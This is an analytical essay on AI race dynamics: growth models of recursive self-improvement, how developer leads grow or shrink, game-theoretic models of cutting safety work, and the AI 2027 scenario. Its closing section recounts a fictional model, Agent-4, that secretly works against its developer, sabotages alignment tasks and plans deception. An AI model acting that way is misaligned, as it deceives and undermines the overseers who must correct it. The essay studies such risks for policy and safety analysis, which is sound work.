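Economists have reasons to expect a small lead to grow and reasons to expect it to shrink. In a standard model of research, the rate of progress is δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, the amount of labour is compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency. If *A* is that efficiency and compute stays fixed, the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is then hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of extra AI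 researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

This assumes that more AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute, and the evidence on that is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how well labour and research compute substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of its model gave different results.

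Ord also shows that the power law leaves out some possibilities, such as dA/dt = A·log(A), where capability grows faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. In the general case dA/dt = f(A), capability reaches infinity in finite time only if the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite. The table applies some of his growth laws to two developers with a fixed lag between them.

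| Growth law | How capability grows | Ratio of leader to follower, with a fixed lag |
|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = k | In a straight line | Falls towards 1 |
| dA/dt = kA | Exponentially | Stays constant |
| dA/dt = A·log(A) | As an exponential of an exponential | Grows without limit, but is finite at every date |
| dA/dt = A² | Hyperbolically | Grows without limit as the leader nears a fixed date |

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. A company trains a model, which then helps to build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit in before any given date, so capability cannot reach infinity by then, however large the steps are. Capability can reach infinity in a finite period only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into that period.

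Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But chips take time to manufacture and models take time to train, and Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore considers growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite to be the default form of an explosion.

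The effect of a one-month lead also depends on how long each generation of models takes to build. If each generation takes six months, the leader has the better model for one month out of every six, and the two developers are level for the other five. If each generation takes a week, the leader is always about four generations ahead.

Ord finds it plausible that growth will start at its human-driven exponential rate and speed up as AI shortens the generation time. It would then settle into a much faster exponential when the generation time can't fall any further, and finally flatten out at a ceiling set by something like the hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm. For two developers a month apart, the ratio would rise while growth was speeding up, hold steady during the fast exponential, and fall back towards 1 as the leader flattened out and the follower caught up. The leader's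 advantage would be temporary unless it did something irreversible in the meantime, or had a higher ceiling because it had more compute.

The data would make it hard to tell which phase had begun. Ord points out that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never reach a vertical line if it continued in this way, although it looks as if it is approaching one. A lead can also become valuable without explosive growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a probability of about 60% that an intelligence explosion driven by software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. At that average pace, a three-month lead would equal at least nine months of progress at the old rate.

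### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoff, and his mistake

The examples so far assume that the follower's lag stays fixed. That assumption was the weak point in a 2019 argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, that even a slow takeoff could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. By a slow takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a 30-year technological lead would plausibly have been enough to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of about four months to three years should be enough in a slow takeoff. Leads of that size are already fairly common in technology, and a leader that kept its discoveries to itself might keep its lead for a few years.

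Christiano objected mainly to the hoarding. Companies normally pay to use each other's innovations, and the revenue funds further research. A project that refused to sell would have less money than its competitors and fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies can run for years on investors' money. Another commenter noted that a company can also sell access to an AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

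Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument, for a reason he thought all his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas that only the leader has, and the time a follower needs to catch up. He compares the developers to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project hoards everything, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind supplied 90% of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

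Suppose a follower gains access to 100 new ideas a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else has, so the lead is one year. If public research then speeds up tenfold, the follower needs only about five weeks to gain 100 ideas. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that nobody else has. Kokotajlo concluded that leads shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, which makes a decisive advantage much less likely whenever many parties share in the takeoff.

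He did not give up the conclusion altogether. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also agreed with a commenter that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as the technology does, because they depend on people and institutions. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight its government, since it might capture the government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology.

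The lag in months should shrink if most of the acceleration comes from published research and widely sold tools, but it can last if the acceleration comes from models and methods that each company keeps to itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is about research inside one company, which looks more like the second case. But much of the AI that Anthropic's researchers use is also for sale.

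### How actors can cross a threshold together

Kokotajlo's wind pushes everyone equally, whereas real developers learn more from some rivals than from others. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models these exchanges, starting with a single actor. He defines a recursive reproduction number,

R = χa/σ.

Here *a* is how much a gain in the AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. σ is how much harder further progress becomes as capability advances. Suppose a small gain could make later research 3% more productive, 80% of that benefit reaches the next system, and the gain makes further progress 2% harder by using up easy ideas. Then R is 0.8 × 3 ÷ 2 = 1.2. R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, a small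 extra gain leads to larger gains in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the effects die away.

In the basic model, more money, chips or researchers speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that the process amplifies itself, and a process that has only just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration. Past the threshold, an extra gain can grow at most R-fold per development cycle, however much research the actor does, so the length of the cycle limits the speed, much as the generation time does for Ord. R falls again as research nears the limits of current methods, unless a breakthrough extends those limits.

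For several actors, Burtsev arranges the gains in a matrix **K**. Each entry on the diagonal is one actor's own reproduction number. The entry in row *i* and column *j* measures how much a gain at actor *j* contributes to later gains at actor *i*, after allowing for the growing difficulty of *i*'s research. The network as a whole amplifies gains if the matrix's spectral radius (its largest eigenvalue, since no entry is negative) is greater than 1.

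Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7. If one works alone, a gain of 10 points leads to 7 points in the next round, then 4.9, and soon almost nothing. Now suppose each laboratory also picks up 0.4 of the other's gains. If both start with a gain of 10 points, each gains 11 in the next round, 7 from its own work and 4 from its rival's, and 12.1 in the round after that. The spectral radius is 1.1, so the pair is above the threshold of 1 although neither laboratory is above it alone.

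Ideas have to flow both ways for the gains to keep growing. If one laboratory picks up 0.4 of its rival's gains and gives nothing back, the spectral radius is only 0.7 and the gains fade. So in this model, a follower that only copies can close the gap without pushing the pair over the threshold.

Burtsev simulates three ways of organising the field. For each, he records when an actor first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and when one first reaches superintelligence.

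| Configuration | Set-up | Years to first AGI | Years to first superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | The leader's own reproduction number is 1.00 and its two rivals are below 1; little exchange; normal research effort; delay of 0.3 years before a gain feeds back | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | All three actors are below 1; strong exchange; 20% less effort; delay of 0.5 years | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
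| Global competition | All blocs are below 1; uneven exchange brings the network to about 1.15; 20% more effort; delay of 1 year | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

Global competition reaches AGI first because it has the most research effort. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed laboratories need, even though its actors put in less effort. But the configurations differ in effort, delay and exchange, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to exchange.

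Burtsev states that all the strategic parameters are illustrative and that the scenarios are not forecasts. He set the time scale by assuming that, without feedback from AI to research, AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly the median in expert surveys that predate the advances of 2026. Only the order of the results matters, and even that might change with other parameters.

The times are for the first actor to cross each line, so they don't show how far behind the others are. Burtsev reports that the laboratories gradually drift apart in the closed configuration. Free exchange would presumably keep actors closer together, but in his example it also brings superintelligence sooner after AGI. There may therefore be a trade-off between keeping the leading developers level and slowing the passage to superintelligence.

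### How followers catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts catching up into one equation. The follower's capability grows at a rate of

*a* + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where *a* is the follower's own research and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls this learning diffusion. In his main example δ is 10.6%, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. He did not measure either figure. He worked them out from an assumed lag of six months and an assumed catch-up time of 12 months, both borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

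The catch-up time is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. It is longer than the lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes and must do the last part mostly by itself. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much research capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. So two followers with the same lag can differ greatly in how quickly they could catch up.

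Copying alone can't take a follower past the leader, but it can keep the lag short. Suppose the leader's capability grows exponentially, and a follower does no research of its own but closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month. If the leader's capability doubles every 12 months, the follower settles about seven and a half months behind, and the leader's AI is 1.5 times as capable. If the leader's capability doubles every month, the follower is about three months behind, but the leader's AI is 7.5 times as capable. The follower could truthfully announce that it had cut its lag by more than half, even though its AI had fallen much further behind in capability.

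A rival that stole the weights of the leader's best model (the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself) would immediately close the gap in models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that less ambitious operations could also erase a substantial part of a leader's lead, though it treats such considerations as inconclusive. An intelligence explosion might still open a large gap before the theft.

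A thief gets the model but not the computers to run it on. In the research equation that Ord uses, the amount of AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. If the thief has a tenth of the leader's compute and λ is one half, the two start level but the thief advances at about a third of the leader's speed. A thief may also need time to learn to use what it has taken. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans. Unlike blueprints for a bomb, a stolen AI researcher could shorten that delay by explaining its own code.

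A follower may not need to steal anything if the leader sells access. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill imagines that OpenAI trains one model, which trains a second, which trains a third. A fast follower then uses the third model to build a fourth and takes the lead, having spent far less on research because it didn't develop the earlier models. Whitfill asks whether the leader could prevent this, legally or technically. Commenters suggested that even if the leader didn't keep its best models internal, it could limit how much outsiders run them, which might be enough because automated research needs so much running time. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models to hinder distillation.

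Ideas have long spread between companies through published papers, shared software, and researchers who change employers. These channels will probably matter less as AI takes over the research, because fewer people will understand the latest methods well enough to publish them or take them to a competitor. Theft would become more valuable, because more of a company's knowledge would be in its models and logs.

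### How leaders pull away

More compute widens a lead most directly, but how concentrated power becomes depends on which feedback loop speeds up. *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that an explosion in software alone would by default concentrate power in one country or company, while one that also involved making better chips and more of them would spread power across many countries and industries. One company can run the software loop on its own. Ord estimates that designing better pretraining takes months, while designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. AI might shorten the hardware loop considerably, but that loop would still involve many firms, most of which want to sell to more than one customer.

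A leader can also pull away without RSI. At the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economic blocs with gaps in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Sytsma calls this a flywheel. Working against it, the follower imitates the leader's technology, and the leader's use of AI approaches saturation. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when

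βρ > λₓλ_z,

where β is the effect of use on quality, ρ is the effect of quality on use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. If each gap would close at about 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the leader escapes as soon as β and ρ are both above 0.2.

A chip shortage at first slows the leader down. But the leader can use its higher income to buy more hardware and deploy its AI more widely, which improves the AI and raises its income again. If it reinvests enough, the shortage holds back only the follower. Slow capital markets delay this process but don't prevent it, at least when hardware is plentiful.

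Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen parameters and found that leads either faded or compounded into extreme dominance. We can learn very little from how often dominance occurred. Nobody has data on β and ρ, so he drew both evenly from between 0 and 1, while his rates of closure go no higher than 0.30 for quality and 0.36 for use. With plentiful hardware, at least about 65% of the draws must therefore meet the condition for divergence, whatever the real world is like. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. His finding about timing seems more useful. A follower benefits much more from intervening while the gap is small, and late intervention works better against a flywheel than against an intelligence explosion.

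The flywheel depends on customers, so a leader that withholds its best model to keep it from rivals also loses some of the use that would improve it. Kokotajlo thought a front-runner had other advantages, because talent and investment go to whoever is known to be ahead, and large companies often lobby for rules that keep competitors out. If those advantages let a leader keep its best model private for long enough, theft would be the main way for rivals to catch up quickly.

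## Why close competitors may cut safety work

A developer that tests its AI thoroughly before using it to build the next one spends time and chips it could have used to get ahead. With no rival close behind, it loses little by being careful. If a rival is one month behind, a two-month safety check gives the lead to that rival, which may have skipped the check. Game theorists have modelled this choice since 2013, and in most of their models close competition makes developers less careful. Their results differ on whether seeing a rival's progress helps, and on whether fear of a catastrophe could stop the race.

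### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

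A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", the loss it feels when somebody else wins. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the gap between them is Δ. The leader picks a safety level *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it can expect almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if

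s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader whose safety is above Δ/e therefore loses the race, and one whose safety is below it takes unnecessary risk. In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

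With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 between the leader and the follower, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5 from overtaking and only 0.3 from giving way. With a gap of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

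The follower never wins this race, but the leader cuts its precautions because the follower might otherwise win. This leaves both teams worse off. With the small gap, the expected payoff is 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower, compared with 1 and 0.5 if the leader could be completely safe and still win.

These numbers are not estimates, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or put capability and caution on the same scale. The useful part is the mechanism, in which the leader can do only as much safety work as its lead allows without being overtaken.

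### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ to see what happens on average. When μ is large, differences in capability decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety work. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

The effect of the number of teams is easiest to see in the case without any knowledge. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. Lowering safety also adds a risk of ε/n, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less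 to lose by lowering its safety.

The table shows the average probability of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is the middle row at μ = 6, where a disaster is less likely with five teams than with two. Teams in that row know only their own capability, and they take large risks only if they are weak. With five teams, the winner is rarely weak.

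The teams are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own, and the paper calls this an information hazard. With this moderate enmity, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own at μ = 1, but more dangerous at μ = 6. At μ = 6, a near tie at the top is enough to make the leader take risks when capabilities are public, and near ties are much more common than races in which every team is weak.

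The teams in the model choose only once, whereas real companies can watch a rival and respond, so this result doesn't show that AI companies should hide their progress from each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own progress at a rate α and fall with its rival's progress at a rate β.

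In the simplest version, the danger is a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two evenly matched firms can't keep to the pace of safety research, because either would gain by racing. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, racing and keeping to the pace of safety research are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

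Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a fixed lag, until it deploys them. A firm that stops pacing itself can then build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, pacing continues only if the lag is short enough. Knowing a rival's capabilities lets each firm in this model check whether the other is still holding back, whereas in the 2013 model it lets a leader judge how little safety work it can do and still stay ahead.

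The second model seems more realistic for companies that release AI systems every few months. A very fast takeoff might leave time for only one decision, which would make the 2013 result more relevant.

### What changes when the race is less simple

The 2013 model has one winner, but finishing second may not be so bad, and anything that makes it more attractive has the same effect as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause to the model, in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits from AI. If sharing halved enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, a gap of 0.1 would support a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

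*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory ruins all three. In the main example, each laboratory spends 50% of its compute on capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a head start counts for half as much, each spends 8%, takeoff lasts 29 months, and the probability falls to 49%. The 75% is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the absolute figures.

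His equation for when a laboratory will accept delay helps to explain why the race is so hard to leave. A racing laboratory accepts one more month only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the takeoff) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is *N* times *r* because each laboratory counts the damage to its own stake and ignores the damage to the others'. The second term is what a laboratory gains by beating the others. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3%. Three laboratories deciding together would accept the month for 0.25%, one thirty-third as much. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the ratio between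 the two figures falls to about seven.

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety also reduces speed by one unit. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety just to make an AI that works in the real world. This objection has some merit, since poor control can also slow developers down, as it did when OpenAI shut down its training service in July 2026. But it covers only failures that appear early and hurt the developer. An AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to need to would still seem like a good product at first.

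In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each spends a larger share on speed. Bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors. Beyond a critical number of firms, each keeps trying to win even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because its rivals could cause the same catastrophe without it.

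A rule requiring every laboratory to devote more compute to safety would lower the risk of catastrophe, but the laboratories would offset some of the benefit by doing more capability research. In Gan's model, when the share of compute each laboratory devotes to safety rises from 5% to 25%, the laboratories raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, using all their remaining compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If safety research instead became a quarter more productive, the probability would fall from 75% to 63% at unchanged speed, but the laboratories would speed up, bringing it to 66%.

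Teams in the 2013 model can't make promises to each other either. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda told UChicago News that if one company could convincingly commit to going slower and more safely, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. In his main example, one of the three laboratories almost stops its capability research, and the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the same limit on all three would bring.

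Real promises have been weaker than the ones in these models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the revision, explains that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is understandable for a company in a close race, but a promise that lapses unless rivals slow down gives them little reason to do so.

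Experiments offer a rough check on whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately. It also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

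The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were about as reckless with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 players, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move just after their opponent had, and when they were behind. These patterns fit the idea that rivals' behaviour and a fear of falling behind drive recklessness, but the researchers devised the analysis after seeing the main results, so the patterns need to be replicated. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas the disasters in the models hit everyone.

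The two-team example with a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5 has so far had no regulator. Suppose the law now requires a safety level of at least 0.6. The follower can't go lower than that, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.7 without losing. The winner's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.7, which is above the legal minimum because the leader can again use its advantage to be more careful.

A safety rule works only if it binds every serious competitor. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within a country, since governments already handle this kind of problem in aviation and nuclear power. There is no equivalent authority over countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of domestic regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground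 to competitors.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Without an authority above them, states would stop racing only if stopping were in each one's interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when it would be. In its model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause until it is safe. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused, but a state that pauses while its rival races is less likely to win.

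A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory, but in this model *C* can be many times the value of winning.

The table gives one state's expected payoff when both states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). It uses the paper's formulas and its lower level of technological uncertainty, at which a state that races has about an 82% chance of beating an equally capable state that pauses.

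| This state's choice, then its rival's | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race, pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause, race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race, race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 3, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. At *C* = 10, each does better by pausing even if its rival races. The shifts between these three situations occur when *C* is about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win.

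Both cutoffs fall if the prize is smaller or the technology is more uncertain. They are about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the winner's payoff, and about 0.8 and 2.2 if the whole prize is at stake and the uncertainty is twice as large.

When one state is clearly ahead, another outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning even at a careful pace, and the follower sees a chance to win and races. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the other settings as in the table, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above that range, both states pause.

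A "moratorium" in this game removes the entire risk, and one of the states then wins safely. A pause that left some of the risk, or a permanent ban that gave nobody the benefits, would look less attractive. The states also choose only once, and neither has to check whether the other has stopped.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite expert statements, polls of Americans, and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh a catastrophe against losing to each other, which is what *C* measures.

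*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an earlier model that leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision whether to move first, because a competitor suffers it no matter who causes it. The decision then depends on fear of the rival, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The harm doesn't cancel out in the moratorium game, because a state that pauses may still win, which would make the world safe. The two models therefore differ on whether one state's restraint lowers the total danger when its rival keeps going. Restraint achieves little if both sides eventually build superintelligence or if the careful side has almost no chance of finishing first.

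Carlsmith gives an example in which whether to rush depends on what the rival does. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, you have good reason to rush as well. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which few benefits could justify. A government that assumes its rival will race can therefore cause the race it feared. Carlsmith also warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever the others do, and won't want an agreement at all.

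### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

If agreement is unlikely, one country or company could try to get so far ahead that it has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected that developers might need to pause for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin and would almost certainly keep racing. He thought a treaty would be too unstable, since either side could break it and reach superintelligence first. He therefore argued that an alliance of democracies should build a healthy lead and give up part of it for safety when necessary.

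The 2013 model supports the claim that a larger lead allows more safety work, but it only assumes that the leader will use its lead this way. In the model, a team gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it does as much safety work as it can without losing its lead. A real leader can instead use that time to get further ahead, earn money, or gain military power.

Aschenbrenner's own view of the stakes makes it harder for a government to use a lead for safety work. He wrote that a lead of mere months could be militarily decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. If so, a government that spends those months on testing gives up the advantage it raced for, just when it most fears its rival.

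People who plan for close races expect leaders to give in to the temptation to cut safety work, at least in part. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time there is for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and a determined American government one to three. A leading company acting alone would have two to nine months. In the least favourable of the four plans, a small team inside a company works with little support and a limited share of the compute. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a developer 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors will lean towards going ahead, and will accept a large chance of an AI takeover to improve its odds of winning. No real leader has yet tested this assumption.

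Carlsmith calls using a lead to slow down and work on safety "burning" it, and likes that a single cautious actor can do this without anyone's permission. But the lead limits how much time is available, and if several developers race to gain a lead they can later burn, none of them may get much of one. Their racing then adds to the pressure that made everyone careless. Timing also matters, because a leader that burns its lead before dangerous systems exist won't have that time when there are dangerous systems to test.

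In late 2026, any one of the top three American companies that paused for a few months could expect the other two to pass it, unless it privately had a much stronger system. The United States led China by roughly three months, but no single company could use that time for safety work, because its domestic rivals would keep going. The American companies could use it only if they slowed down together.

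## Two scenarios that differ in how many companies lead

Game-theoretic models of an AI race leave out thefts, leaks, accidents and public anger, any of which could change how fast companies move. The AI Futures Project has tried to include them by writing scenarios, which are month-by-month stories with dates and numbers. In *AI 2027*, a single American company is well ahead of its domestic rivals. In a later scenario, the leading company has two American rivals only a month behind. Humanity does better in the later scenario than in the *AI 2027* ending that the project thought more likely. But the later scenario also changes several other assumptions, so the number of leading companies can't fully explain the better outcome.

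### AI 2027 and its two endings

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more readable. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads, and the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind. Its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI compute.

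OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. This multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Overall progress speeds up less, because about half of it normally comes from adding chips, and chips still arrive at the normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast.

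In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The theft narrows OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent but doesn't close it, because DeepCent has far fewer chips to run the stolen model on. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 compared with OpenBrain's 25.

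OpenBrain's American rivals hardly affect the story. In July 2027 they release AIs nearly as capable as OpenBrain's were in January. They also lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but it already has the President's support. The White House draws up a plan to seize the rivals' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

The turning point comes in September with Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is misaligned and secretly works against OpenBrain, but the company has only circumstantial evidence of this. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been working to sabotage them, and probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception. The safety team wants to shelve it and go back to the older Agent-3. Others at the company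 point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of progress at the old pace, unless OpenBrain reaches the limits of its methods first.

A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times in October. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to choose between racing and slowing down.

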